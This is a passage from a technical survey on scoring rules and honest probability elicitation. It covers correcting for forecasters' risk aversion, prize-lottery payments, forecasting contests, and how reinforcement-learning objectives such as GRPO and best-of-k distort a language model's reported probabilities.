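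These gains are real for mathematics, but a probability score is not a right-or-wrong reward. With the log score, the recommended β = 2 is in the range where a model does best to claim certainty at random. With the ordinary quadratic score it is exactly at the limit, and with the summed Brier score it is over it. Even at β = 1 with the log score, training gives a model no reason to stop scattering its reports. In a large group, the average advantage of a report q is

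pq/m + (1 − p)(1 − q)/(1 − m) − 1,

which is zero for every q once the mean m equals p.

### Best-of-k objectives

Other methods train directly on the best of k answers. For graded rewards, the objective is max@k, the expected highest reward among k answers, which equals pass@k when rewards are 0 or 1. This objective addresses a problem illustrated in *The Best of N Worlds* (Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2025), where GRPO training on programming tasks raised a model's pass@1 from 21.1% to 25.7% but lowered its pass@128 from 54.1% to 51.6%. The paper's method improved max@k by up to 3.7 percentage points over the alternatives tested.

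In *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients*, Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026) reduced the noise in this kind of training by subtracting a better baseline. On mathematics problems, their method improved average pass@256 over PKPO, an earlier best-of-k method, by 5.2% for one model and 2.4% for another.

*Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (Matrenok, Menet and colleagues, 2026) shows how these objectives change the reward when training also penalises drift from the original model. With right-or-wrong rewards, pass@k has the same optimum as ordinary training in which a correct answer earns k(1 − s)^(k−1), where s is the success rate at that optimum. Pass@k therefore also changes only the weight of each question. For k = 4, a correct answer earns 2.9 on a question with a 10% success rate and 0.004 on one with a 90% success rate.

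With graded rewards, however, max@k applies a curve to the reward itself. The curve's slope at reward r is k·F(r)^(k−1), where F(r) is the share of the model's answers that earn r or less. The slope is close to zero for the worst answers and rises to k for the best, so the objective is risk-seeking over samples.

Suppose a model gives two probability reports for an event and only the better score counts. If it could choose both reports together, it should choose 0 and 1, because one of them is sure to be exactly right and earn the highest possible score. No other pair guarantees this for an uncertain event. The model should choose this pair whatever it believes, so a reader can't learn from it how likely the event is.

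In practice the model draws its samples independently and cannot guarantee one of each, so the optimum is a spread of reports. Let F(t) now be the share of reports at or below t. If the event happens, the higher report is the better one, and it is at or below t with probability F(t)². If it doesn't happen, the lower report is better, and it is above t with probability [1 − F(t)]². Under the quadratic score, the expected loss of the better report is the integral, over t from 0 to 1, of

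2p(1 − t)F(t)² + 2(1 − p)t[1 − F(t)]².

Minimising this at each t gives

odds of F(t) = odds(t) / odds(p).

Other strictly proper scores differ only in how they weight the values of t, so they lead to the same distribution of reports. With two samples and a belief of 0.5, the model should report a number drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. With a belief of 0.7, the median report is 0.7, but only half the reports lie between 0.44 and 0.88. With four samples and the same belief, a quarter of the reports should be below 0.08 and another quarter above 0.98.

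At a belief of 0.7, the better of two such reports has an expected quadratic loss of 0.145, compared with 0.21 for an honest report. But a single such report has an expected loss of 0.29, which is worse than always answering one half. A program can run tests to pick the best of several pieces of code before anyone uses it, but nobody can pick the best of several forecasts until the outcome is known. A prize for the most accurate forecaster gives people a similar incentive to gamble.

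### Missing tests on forecasts

No published experiment seems to have used an entropic, CVaR or best-of-k objective to train models to report probabilities, at least among preprints since June 2025. The distortions in this section are therefore predictions from the mathematics, and nobody knows how closely a real training run would match them.

The closest evidence comes from paired runs by Ye and colleagues, in which the damage from GRPO's division by the standard deviation grew as training went on. This suggests that models respond to a distorted objective, but the runs didn't test a risk-sensitive one.

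Bereket and Leskovec's simulation would be an easy place to start testing these predictions. Best-of-k training should make repeated answers to one question vary widely, with their median near the true rate. An entropic objective over samples with the log score and β above 1 should split the answers between the two ends of the probability scale, with their mean near the true rate.

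## Correcting for a risk attitude that is known or measured

Anyone who pays a risk-averse forecaster can correct for her risk aversion before or after she reports. Changing the payment beforehand can make it optimal for her to report truthfully again, but the payer must know her utility function. Correcting her reports afterwards doesn't change the scoring rule and requires only the curve that shows what she reports for each belief. This correction fails where the curve is flat, because different beliefs then produce the same report.

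### Changing the payment

Let h be a proper score and u the reporter's utility function. We can pay her u⁻¹(h), the amount of money that has utility h for her, instead of h. Her utility from the payment is then h, so maximising her expected utility also maximises her expected score, and honesty is optimal. Liu and Saona credit this observation to a 2010 paper by Fang and colleagues, while Carvalho (2015), in *Tailored proper scoring rules elicit decision weights*, traces it to Robert Winkler in 1969. Every value of h must be a utility that some payment can produce. For example, exponential utility is always negative, so h must be negative.

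Suppose the reporter has exponential utility with a coefficient of 2, and the payer wants to use the quadratic score. With c = e⁻², or about 0.135, the payment is

−½ ln[c + (1 − c)(q − y)²].

Her utility from this is −c − (1 − c)(q − y)², which is the quadratic score apart from a constant and a positive multiplier. The payment runs from 0 to 1, like the quadratic score in the form 1 − (q − y)². The table compares the two when her belief is 0.75. Each pair lists the payment if the event happens, then the payment if it doesn't. "Value to her" is the certain payment she would find equally good.

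| Report | Quadratic payment | Value to her | Adjusted payment | Value to her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.75 or 0.75 | 0.750 | 0.52 or 0.52 | 0.523 |
| 0.64 | 0.87 or 0.59 | 0.784 | 0.70 or 0.36 | 0.589 |
| 0.75 | 0.94 or 0.44 | 0.759 | 0.83 or 0.24 | 0.606 |

Her best report moves from 0.64 to the honest 0.75.

Liu and Saona prove that all rules that make honesty optimal under exponential utility have the same form. If θ is the coefficient of risk aversion, the payment must be

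S(q, y) = −(1/θ) ln[G(q) + g(q)(y − q)],

where G is a positive concave function on the interval from 0 to 1 and g(q) is its slope at q. To see why, write A for e^(−θS). Maximising expected utility is the same as minimising the expected value of A, and for any fixed report this expected value is a straight line when plotted against the belief. Honesty is optimal if, at every belief, the lowest line is the one that belongs to the honest report. The lowest points of a set of straight lines form a concave curve, and this curve is G. The result is Savage's representation turned upside down. In the example, G(q) is c + (1 − c)q(1 − q). Liu and Saona extend the theorem to any finite number of outcomes.

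A developer training a model can often correct for a distorted score more easily than someone paying a person can, because the developer chose the function that distorts it. If a system passes every reward through tanh, the developer can supply the inverse tanh of half the quadratic score, which tanh turns back into half the quadratic score. Clipping has no inverse, but it leaves scores within its limits unchanged. This kind of adjustment can't remove the effect of GRPO's division by the standard deviation, because that division isn't a fixed function of the score.

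### Paying for research as well as honesty

A forecaster may also have to do costly research before she has a belief worth reporting. Liu and Saona ask which rule, among those that keep her report honest and pay between 0 and 1, makes her willing to pay the most for that research.

Suppose her initial belief is one half, and research will move it to 0.75 or 0.25 with equal probability. With a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, she would pay at most 0.034 for the research under the ordinary quadratic score and 0.083 under the adjusted payment. She would pay up to 0.240 under a rule that pays 1 for a report on the correct side of one half and 0 otherwise. When her initial belief is one half, no rule within the payment limits would make her willing to pay more.

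For other initial beliefs, Liu and Saona find that the function G in the best rule is an upside-down V with its peak at the initial belief. The payments depend only on that belief and on θ, so the payer needn't know how informative the research will be. But all reports on the same side of the peak earn the same payments, so the rule is not strictly proper. The payer can make it strictly proper by bending each side of the V slightly, which weakens the incentive to do research only slightly.

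Greater risk aversion doesn't always weaken that incentive. In the example with the side-of-one-half rule, the most she would pay is 0.25 if she is risk neutral and 0.263 at θ = 0.69. That amount falls towards zero only when θ becomes large.

### When the payer has the wrong utility function

Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller object that adjusted payments require precise knowledge of the forecaster's utility. In most experiments that measure risk aversion, researchers assume a family of utility functions, such as exponential utility, and estimate a coefficient within it. These estimates are noisy, and Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller cite evidence that a person's emotional state can change her risk aversion.

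The next table shows what happens if the payer wrongly assumes a coefficient of 2. The forecaster's probability is always 0.75. In the last column, the payer leaves the quadratic score unchanged and corrects the forecaster's report afterwards, using the log-odds formula with the same assumed coefficient.

| True coefficient | Report under quadratic score | Report under adjusted payment | Quadratic report, corrected afterwards |
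|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (risk neutral) | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.68 |

If the forecaster is less risk averse than the payer assumed, the adjusted payment makes her exaggerate. For coefficients of 0 and 1, it distorts her reports more than the unadjusted score does. Correcting her reports afterwards also gives wrong probabilities, but the error is smaller, and an analyst can redo the correction with a better estimate of the coefficient. This favours correcting the reports when the risk attitude is uncertain. No fixed payment can make precise, honest reports strictly best for every risk attitude.

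### People who distort probabilities

Knowing the utility function exactly may not be enough to correct a person's probability reports. According to rank-dependent theories of choice, a person weights the better-paid outcome by W(p) instead of its probability p, and gives the other outcome the remaining weight, 1 − W(p). In experiments, W(p) is commonly higher than p when p is small and lower than p when p is moderate or large.

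Carvalho proves that such a person reports her decision weights rather than her beliefs under a payment tailored to her utility function. With the weighting functions that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman estimated in 1992, she reports a belief of 0.8 as 0.607 if all payments are gains and as 0.743 if all are losses, because people weight gains and losses differently. Adding a constant to every score can turn losses into gains, so it can change the report even after a perfect correction for utility.

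If the payer knows W, she can recover the belief by applying W⁻¹ to the report. For example, a report of 0.607 gives 0.8. With several outcomes, she first applies W⁻¹ to the report for the best-paid outcome, which gives its probability. She then applies W⁻¹ to the combined report for the two best-paid outcomes, subtracts the first probability to get the second, and continues down the list.

Carvalho shows that tailored rules can also measure W, through reports on events of known probability. But the procedure has many steps, and it depends on which theory of choice is assumed. Under another theory he considers, the same belief of 0.8 leads to a report of 0.569. Someone who corrected this report with the Tversky–Kahneman function would infer a belief of 0.75.

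### Reading beliefs off a curve

Offerman and his co-authors found a way to correct reports without choosing a theory. Offerman, Sonnemans and colleagues, in *A Truth-Serum for Non-Bayesians* (2009), measure how a person responds to a scoring rule when she knows the probabilities, then assume that she responds in the same way when she doesn't. The procedure has four steps:

1. Ask her to report on events of known probability, such as the results of coin tosses, and pay her by the scoring rule.
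2. Plot her reports against the known probabilities and fit a curve.
3. Ask for a report on the event of interest, with the same rule and the same payments.
4. Find the known probability at which the curve gives that report. This is her corrected belief.

If a forecaster reports 0.64 for an event that she knows has a probability of 0.75, then when she reports 0.64 for an event whose probability is unknown, she believes the probability is 0.75. The analyst does not need to know whether her utility function, her decision weights or both distorted the report.

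Offerman and colleagues tested 93 subjects on known probabilities spaced 0.05 apart. They also asked the subjects to judge, as a percentage, how likely uncertain statements were to be true. The instructions give the example that snow fell in Amsterdam in March 1861. On the known probabilities, subjects reported exactly one half 15.3% of the time, although that was correct only 5% of the time.

The method is laborious because each person has to give about twenty extra reports before the first useful one. Andersen, Fountain and colleagues (2010), in *Estimating Subjective Probabilities*, add that the known and uncertain events must use identical tasks and incentives, which may be impractical outside a laboratory. The central assumption may also fail, because many people dislike betting on unknown probabilities more than on known ones, and the method would count this dislike as part of the belief.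 Kothiyal, Spinu and Wakker (2011), in *Comonotonic Proper Scoring Rules to Measure Ambiguity and Subjective Beliefs*, note that decision theorists disagree on whether the dislike should be counted as part of the belief.

### Flat stretches

The excess of reports at one half points to a more basic problem, which is that different beliefs can produce the same report. Suppose W gives both the event and its opposite a weight below one half. Moving the report away from one half in either direction makes one outcome better paid, but that outcome has too little weight to justify the move, so she stays at one half. In an example from Kothiyal and colleagues, with square-root utility and a typical weighting function, she reports one half for every belief from 0.43 to 0.57, so the curve is flat over that range.

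Kothiyal and colleagues remove the flat stretch by adding a constant to the payment when the event happens. For the quadratic score, they pay 2 − (1 − q)² if it happens and 1 − q² if it doesn't. The constant doesn't depend on the report, so the rule is still proper. The event is now the better-paid outcome for every report above 0, so its decision weight never switches. The curve then rises over its whole range, and the same four steps recover every belief.

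The added constant also lets us measure the lower half of the curve. Under the ordinary quadratic score, the better-paid outcome is always the one the reporter considers more likely, so her reports don't reveal how she weights unlikely events. Offerman and colleagues assumed that the lower half mirrors the upper half, but the constant makes this assumption unnecessary.

However, the uncorrected reports end up much further from people's beliefs. The report that pays the same whatever happens is now 0, so risk aversion pulls every report towards 0. With exponential utility and a coefficient of 2, a belief of 0.75 leads to a report of 0.39, and a belief of 0.50 to a report of 0.26. This makes the method unsuitable for anyone who also wants to use the raw reports. The method also requires a bounded score, which rules out the log score. Kothiyal and colleagues warn that noise in the reports causes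 large errors wherever the curve is shallow. They derived the method mathematically and did not test it on subjects.

Some flat stretches are harder to remove. A reporter who maximises CVaR at level 0.5 reports one half for every belief between 0.25 and 0.75. With the added constant, she reports 2p − 1 for beliefs above one half and 0 for all beliefs below it, so the flat stretch moves but stays the same length. Asking a second time, with the constant on the opposite outcome, would recover the beliefs below one half. At levels below 0.5, even two questions can't recover beliefs in the middle of the range.

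A floor under the log score causes the same problem at the ends of the scale, where a report of 0 could mean any of a range of low beliefs.

Changing the payment can sometimes work here because it takes effect before the information is lost. The reporter described earlier, who counts each point below a par of 0.75 double, reports one half for a whole range of beliefs. If the payer halves every shortfall below par, her doubling restores the original score and she reports honestly. This works only if the payer knows where par is and par does not move when the payments change.

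### Estimating risk attitude and belief together

Andersen and colleagues combine scoring-rule reports with a separate test of risk attitude. They paid 140 students at the University of Central Florida to do both in the week before the 2008 US presidential election. Each student chose between lotteries 45 times and gave probability reports on several events, with up to $100 at stake in each part. Half the students reported under the quadratic score and half under the linear score.

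The lottery choices reveal the shape of the utility function because the lotteries' probabilities are known. The reports depend on both the utility function and the belief. Maximum likelihood estimation finds the utility function, belief and rate of random error that together make all the observed choices and reports most probable. The table gives the results under ordinary expected utility and under a model that also allows for decision weights.

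| Event | Average report | Corrected, expected utility | Corrected, with decision weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrat wins the presidency | 71% | 80% | 93% |
| Winner leads the popular vote by 5 points or more | 59% | 62% | 65% |
| Winner leads by 10 points or more | 28% | 18% | 5% |

The corrections move every estimate away from one half, as they should for risk-averse reporters, but the size of the correction depends heavily on the model. The model with decision weights fitted the lottery choices significantly better, but a single election can't show whether 80% or 93% was closer to what the students believed. Prices on the Iowa prediction market that week implied about 85%, though Andersen and colleagues point out that risk aversion may have affected those prices too.

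Joint estimation also gives a more accurate margin of error, because it accounts for uncertainty about the risk attitude. In one version of the estimate for the 5-point lead, the standard error was 0.079. Treating the estimated risk attitude as exact reduced it to 0.054, which made the estimated belief look more precise than it was.

After the correction, estimates from the quadratic and linear scores did not differ significantly. The linear score isn't proper, but even slightly risk-averse people give intermediate reports under it, and a correction can work with any rule under which reports rise steadily with belief. Andersen and colleagues consider the linear score attractive for this purpose because it is easier to explain.

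Unlike the method of Offerman and colleagues, joint estimation can use risk attitudes measured in other people from the same population, so not everyone has to do both tasks. But it relies on assumptions about the form of utility and error. It also pools people's data, so the estimates describe the average belief of a group, or of a subgroup with the same recorded characteristics. The 2014 journal version of the paper presents joint estimation as an alternative to designing payments that control for risk aversion.

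### The average belief of a group

Sometimes the payer knows how risk attitudes are distributed in a population but not which forecaster has which attitude. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller propose an estimator for this case. For each report, it calculates the belief that would have produced that report under each possible risk attitude and averages these beliefs, weighting each by the share of the population with that attitude. It then averages the results over all forecasters.

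The proof that this estimator converges to the group's true average belief as the group grows contains a mistake. It uses the same population shares of risk attitudes for every report, although the report itself carries information about the forecaster's risk attitude. Suppose everyone believes 0.90 and the payer uses the log score. Half the group is almost risk neutral and reports 0.90, while the other half is risk averse and reports 0.75. The estimator gives both types equal weight for every report, so it corrects 0.90 to 0.944, the average of 0.90 and 0.988, and 0.75 to 0.825, the average of 0.75 and 0.90. The final estimate is 0.884 however large the group is.

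This is still much closer to 0.90 than the average report, 0.825. In simulations that included groups of 20 forecasters, Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller found that the estimator performed well and that the error was manageable even when the payer overestimated risk aversion. The estimator is a useful approximation, but adding more forecasters won't remove the remaining error. To remove it, a method would have to look for the distribution of beliefs that, combined with the known risk attitudes, reproduces all the reports together.

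### Recalibrating a model on resolved questions

Developers can correct a trained model's reports with a similar curve, fitted to outcomes instead of known probabilities. They collect the model's reports on questions that have since resolved and estimate how often events happened for each reported probability. If events with a report of 0.64 happened 75% of the time, they replace future reports of 0.64 with 0.75. A common version uses logistic regression to fit a linear adjustment to the log-odds. Exponential utility combined with the log score divides all log-odds by the same number, so this adjustment would exactly undo that distortion.

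Recalibration adjusts reports to match observed frequencies, whereas the method of Offerman and colleagues recovers what the forecaster believes. Suppose an overconfident forecaster believes that events have a 0.90 probability when they happen 75% of the time, and risk aversion makes her report 0.75. Recalibration leaves her report at 0.75, while a correction for risk attitude raises it to 0.90. The correction is useful for studying her beliefs, but recalibration is usually better for a model, because the goal is usually to get accurate probabilities.

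However, recalibration cannot separate beliefs that training has merged into the same report. In Bereket and Leskovec's simulation, GRPO with division by the standard deviation pushed every report to 0.99 or 0.01. Recalibration would change these reports to about 0.75 and 0.25, the average true rates on either side of one half. The Brier loss would fall from 0.245 to 0.188, compared with 0.167 for honest reports. The model would then be well calibrated, but it would still give the same report whether the true rate was 0.55 or 0.95.

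When an objective rewards scattered reports, the developer needs to average many answers before any recalibration. If 70% of a model's answers to a question are 1 and the rest are 0, recalibrating single answers discards most of the model's information. Averaging recovers 0.7, which the developer can then recalibrate if necessary.

Recalibration also needs far more data than a curve based on known probabilities. Estimating a frequency near 0.7 with a standard error of 0.05 takes about 84 resolved questions for that one report level. The developer needs further resolved questions to test the curve, and a curve that fits one topic may not fit another. Asking the model about dice or coins would avoid the wait for outcomes, but the model can report the probability it calculates from the question unchanged, so its answers may not show how it distorts a real forecast.

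## Paying in chances of a prize

To correct for risk aversion, a payer needs either the forecaster's utility function or a long series of extra reports from her. Without these, no single payment rule that depends only on the report and the outcome can elicit exact probabilities from all forecasters, however risk averse they are. The payer can instead use the score as the forecaster's chance of winning a fixed prize.

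### Why fixed payments fail

Liu and Saona ask which payment rules are proper for every degree of risk aversion at once, for a yes/no event and a forecaster with exponential utility. They find only two kinds. One ignores the report. The other pays a higher amount if the outcome that the report made more likely occurs, and a lower amount otherwise, so it reveals only which side of one half the belief is on. (Both kinds can pay less for a report of exactly 0 or 1 that turns out wrong.)

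The proof starts with an extremely risk-averse forecaster, who cares only about the smaller of her two possible payments. Every report strictly between 0 and 1 must guarantee her the same minimum, or she would choose a report with a higher one whatever she believed. If two reports pay this minimum on the same outcome, they must also pay the same on the other outcome, since otherwise everyone would prefer the one that pays more. That leaves at most two pairs of payments, each with the minimum on a different outcome. A very risk-averse forecaster picks the pair that makes the minimum less likely, so she switches between them at a belief of one half. Less risk-averse forecasters must switch there too, which is possible only if the two higher payments are equal.

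Liu and Saona report that Nicolas Lambert reached a similar conclusion in 2011 for a much broader class of preferences. Fixed payments can generally reveal only whether an event is more likely than not, but a payer can learn the exact probability by randomising over fixed prizes.

Schlag and van der Weele (2013), in *Eliciting Probabilities, Means, Medians, Variances and Covariances without Assuming Risk Neutrality*, prove that no fixed payment rule elicits a probability when the utility function is unknown. They explain that the payer observes only the outcome but has two unknowns, the belief and the utility function. In the reweighting formula, the report depends on the ratio of marginal utilities at the two payments. This ratio is the same for every utility function only if the payments are equal, and under a strictly proper score they can be equal for at most one report.

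### The binarized scoring rule

Hossain and Okui (2013), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule*, turn a score into a chance of winning. For a yes/no event and the quadratic score, the procedure has five steps:

1. The forecaster reports a probability q.
2. The event happens (y = 1) or doesn't (y = 0).
3. The payer calculates her loss, (q − y)², which lies between 0 and 1.
4. The payer draws a number K between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The draw is independent of the report and the outcome.
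5. The forecaster wins a large prize A if her loss is below K. Otherwise she gets a smaller prize B, which can be nothing.

The chance that K exceeds a loss of L is 1 − L, so she wins with probability 1 − (q − y)², which is the quadratic score. Let P be her overall chance of winning, averaged over both outcomes. Her expected utility is

P·u(A) + (1 − P)·u(B) = u(B) + [u(A) − u(B)]·P.

Her expected utility is a straight line in P, whatever the shape of u, because only the values of u at the two prizes matter. If she prefers A to B, she maximises expected utility by maximising P. Since P is her expected quadratic score, she does this by reporting honestly.

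The analyst from earlier believes a project has a 0.75 chance of success but reports 0.64 when the quadratic score pays her in dollars, up to $100. The payer offers a $100 prize instead.

| Report | Chance of winning if the project succeeds | Chance if it fails | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 75.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| 0.64 | 87.0% | 59.0% | 80.0% |
| 0.75 | 93.8% | 43.8% | 81.3% |

If she shades her report to 0.64, she now lowers her chance of winning by 1.2 percentage points and gains no safety in return. This incentive is weak, but it favors truthful reporting for every utility function.

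For this analyst, the lottery gives the same expected utility after each outcome as the adjusted payment from the previous section, scaled up to $100. The lottery costs the payer $81 on average, compared with about $68 for the adjusted payment, which is tailored to her risk aversion. The extra $13 compensates her for the added risk, but with the lottery the payer doesn't need to know her utility function.

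An earlier version of the paper, *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation* (2009), shows that the rule also works under some alternatives to expected utility, including prospect theory. If she weights a chance P of the better prize as W(P), and W is increasing, she still wants P to be as high as possible. Paying in chances of the prize therefore also removes the distortion from decision weights that remained after a perfect correction for utility. This works only if she combines the uncertainty about the event and the random draw into one overall chance.

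She must also have no other stake in the event. Suppose a farmer believes that a drought has probability 0.3, and the prize would be worth twice as much to him in a drought. His effective odds double from 3:7 to 6:7, so he reports about 0.46. Hossain and Okui cite a 1995 proof by Karni and Safra that no scoring rule can solve this problem without full knowledge of the utility function.

Finally, the draw must cover the whole range of possible losses. A forecaster whose loss exceeds the largest possible K has no chance of winning, however large the loss, which has the same effect as a floor under the score. The log score has no largest loss, so a payer who uses it must first clamp the reports.

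The method also works for other quantities that have a suitable bounded score. It elicits a median when the loss is the distance between the report and the result. Schlag and van der Weele, who developed the method independently, also use it to elicit a variance. They score the report against half the squared difference between two independent observations, because the average of that quantity is the variance.

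### From lottery tickets to Karni's mechanism

Schlag and van der Weele trace the idea of paying in lottery tickets to a 1961 paper by Smith. Smith said he had adapted it from Leonard Savage, and Savage later credited Smith. In 1979 Roth and Malouf were the first to use it in an experiment to make people act as if they were risk neutral. Allen applied it to scoring rules in *Discovering Personal Probabilities When Utility Functions are Unknown* (1987). Hossain and Okui say their rule is equivalent to Allen's for the probability of an event and also covers many other quantities.

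Edi Karni's 2009 mechanism achieves the same goal differently. The forecaster reports a probability q, and the payer draws a number r uniformly at random between 0 and 1. If r is at or below q, the forecaster gets a bet that pays a prize if the event happens. Otherwise, she gets a lottery that pays the same prize with probability r.

She swaps the bet for the lottery when r, the lottery's chance of winning, is above her report. She believes the bet wins with probability p, so she wants to swap only when r is above p, and she can ensure this by reporting p. If she believes 0.75 but reports 0.64, she gives up the bet for a lottery with a lower chance of winning when r is between 0.64 and 0.75. If she reports 0.85, she keeps the bet when r is between 0.75 and 0.85, although the lottery would give her a better chance.

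*Explaining the BDM—or Any Random Binary Choice* treats the mechanism as a series of choices in which the forecaster takes either the bet or a 1% chance of the prize, then either the bet or a 2% chance, and so on. The payer picks one of these choices at random and carries it out. According to the paper, David Grether proposed the method in 1981 and Karni later studied it formally.

Averaging over the draw gives the total chance of winning:

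pq + (1 − q²)/2.

For a given outcome y, this is half the quadratic score 1 − (q − y)², plus a term that depends only on y. Karni's mechanism and the binarized quadratic rule therefore reward the same report, but for the same prize, a mistake reduces expected winnings half as much under Karni's. Under his mechanism, reporting 0.64 instead of 0.75 lowers the chance of winning by 0.6 percentage points.

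The lottery is essential. If the payer offered a guaranteed payment of r times the prize instead, the forecaster would give up the bet once that payment matched what the bet was worth to her, and the analyst with a belief of 0.75 and a $100 prize would report only 0.52. Kiefer (2016), in *Incentive-Compatible Elicitation of Quantiles*, makes the same point about a version in which an expert reports a quantile of an unknown quantity, such as a loan default rate, meaning the value it has a given probability of not exceeding. In this version, the first random draw is enough to make a risk-neutral expert honest, but a risk-averse expert also needs the second draw, which decides the lottery.

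### Prize draws as training rewards

A developer can do the same with a model. The training program calculates a score between 0 and 1, then gives a reward of 1 with that probability and 0 otherwise. Suppose some later step applies a function f to each reward. The expected result is

f(0) + [f(1) − f(0)]·P,

so the honest report stays optimal whenever f(1) is greater than f(0). A clip to the range from −1 to 1 has no effect on these rewards. Applying tanh turns a reward of 1 into 0.76, which only makes the training steps smaller. The draw has to come before the transformation, and it can't help if the transformation gives 0 and 1 the same value.

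Paying in chances of a prize adds noise to the rewards. Suppose events happen 75% of the time and the program compares reports of 0.75 and 0.64. The honest report scores 0.0121 more on average. Measuring this difference with a standard error half its size takes about 250 resolved questions with the quadratic score itself, and about 7,100 with a separate prize draw for each report. Using the same draw K for both reports reduces the number to about 2,400, because the reports then get different rewards only when K falls between their losses.

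A developer who knows the transformation should therefore prefer the corrections described earlier, which add no noise. The draw is more useful when someone else runs the training code and may change rewards in a way the developer can't see.

### Group normalisation

Prize draws don't fully remove the distortion caused by GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Ye and colleagues' formula gives the new target by dividing each outcome's believed probability by the spread of rewards under that outcome.

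A reward that is 1 with probability S and 0 otherwise has a standard deviation of √[S(1 − S)]. Suppose the model believes 0.7, all its reports are close to 0.7, and every answer has its own draw. Each answer wins with probability 0.91 if the event happens and 0.51 if it doesn't, so the standard deviations are 0.286 and 0.500. The weights are then 0.7/0.286 = 2.45 and 0.3/0.500 = 0.60, and the target is 2.45/3.05, or 0.80.

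As the reports rise, so does the target, but more slowly. They meet where

q(2 − q)/(1 − q²) = [p/(1 − p)]².

This gives a report of 0.76 for a belief of 0.6, 0.90 for a belief of 0.7, and 0.994 for a belief of 0.9. The ordinary quadratic score has no such stopping point, so prize draws reduce the distortion but don't remove it.

*What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) derives this another way, showing that with 0/1 rewards, GRPO in effect maximises the arcsine of the square root of the success probability. This curve is steepest near 0 and 1 and flattest at one half. For an honest report of 0.7, the curve is steeper at 0.91 than at 0.51, so the model gains by exaggerating. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) also finds that the division biases the gradient of the success rate.

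These results assume a very large group. The distortion is smaller in groups of ordinary size, as the reports that training settles on for a belief of 0.7 show:

| Answers in the group | Report for a belief of 0.7 |
|---|---|
| 2 or 3 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.71 |
| 8 | 0.75 |
| 16 | 0.80 |
| Very large | 0.90 |

When the rewards in a group of two or three differ, their standard deviation has only one possible value, so GRPO divides by a constant. In larger groups, it can take several values, and the typical value depends on the outcome.

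Using one draw K for the whole group removes the distortion. If the event happens, answers with reports above 1 − √K win. If it doesn't, answers with reports below √K win. Either way, the draw sets a threshold t. For any given t, the winners under one outcome are the losers under the other, so the standard deviation is the same. Low thresholds are more likely when the event happens, and high ones when it doesn't. When the two outcomes are weighted by the belief p, being above the threshold is therefore an advantage on average if t is below p and a disadvantage if t is above p. The honest report is on the better side of every threshold, so it has the highest average advantage in a group of any size.

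This correction wastes most of the data. If the reports in a group run from 0.6 to 0.8 and the belief is 0.7, the threshold falls between them only about 17% of the time. Otherwise, every answer in the group gets the same reward and the model learns nothing from it. Leaving out the division is simpler and keeps the full signal.

### CVaR and best-of-k

Prize draws can help with CVaR. If CVaR at level α covers both the event and the draw, a 0/1 reward has a CVaR of

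1 − (chance of failure)/α,

or 0 if the chance of failure exceeds α. An honest report fails with probability p(1 − p), which is never above 0.25. At level 0.5, honesty is therefore the best policy for every belief, which was not true of the ordinary quadratic score.

At level 0.1, however, the incentive disappears for most beliefs. If the belief is between 0.11 and 0.89, every report fails to win the prize more than 10% of the time. All reports then have a CVaR of 0, so the model has no reason to prefer one to another.

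A developer who knows α can restore the incentive for honesty by making failure rarer. If an answer with loss L fails with probability αL, its chance of failure never exceeds α, and the CVaR is 1 minus the expected loss, so honesty is optimal for every belief. But if α is 0.1, at least 90% of answers would earn the full reward whatever they reported, and the model would have to learn from occasional failures.

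In best-of-k training with a separate draw for each answer, all k answers fail with a probability equal to the average loss raised to the power k. Under the quadratic score, the model does best to give the same report every time, with

odds of the report = (odds of the belief)^(1/(2k − 1)).

A model that believes the probability is 0.7 reports 0.57 with two answers and 0.53 with four. With prize draws, the model hedges instead of scattering its reports, because an extra chance of success is worth most under the outcome where its answers usually fail. Neither version makes a single honest report optimal.

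### Contests with one winner

Forecasting contests already pay with a chance of a prize, but they usually give it to whoever has the best total score, which can reward dishonest reports. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, give an example with two forecasters who believe an event has probabilities of 0.8 and 0.9. If both are honest, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she considers 20% likely. If she instead reports a probability above 0.9, she wins if the event happens, which she considers 80% likely.

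In *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007) model forecasters who care about both their own score and beating a rival. They find that such a forecaster should typically report a probability closer to 0 or 1 than the one she believes.

Some contestants act on this incentive. Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 contest to predict college basketball games on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions. He said afterwards that he had modelled both the games and his rivals' likely entries, then searched for the entry most likely to win a prize. Witkowski and colleagues point out that this gives the organiser less accurate forecasts and diverts contestants' effort from forecasting to strategy.

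They also prove that no contest can make honesty strictly best if the reports and outcomes completely determine the winner. There are only finitely many ways to assign a winner to each outcome but infinitely many possible reports, so some different reports must produce the same winner for every outcome.

Their alternative chooses the winner by lottery. With n forecasters and one event, forecaster i wins with probability

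1/n + (1/n)·(Sᵢ − average score of the others),

where all scores lie between 0 and 1. The chances are never negative and always add up to 1. The forecaster can't influence the others' scores, so she maximises her chance of winning by maximising her own expected score. As in the binarized rule, her attitude to risk doesn't matter. The formula builds on the competitive payments in Kilgour and Gerchak's *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules* (2004).

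In the example, the forecaster who believes 0.8 and reports it has a 48.5% chance of winning if the event happens and a 58.5% chance if it doesn't, or 50.5% overall by her own estimate. If she exaggerates to 0.95, her overall chance falls to 49.4%.

Dividing each score by the total score would also produce chances that add up to 1, but forecasters could then gain by misreporting. The total depends on the outcome, so the same improvement in score would add more to a forecaster's chance of the prize under one outcome than under another. Witkowski and colleagues find that this biases reports towards the less likely outcome.

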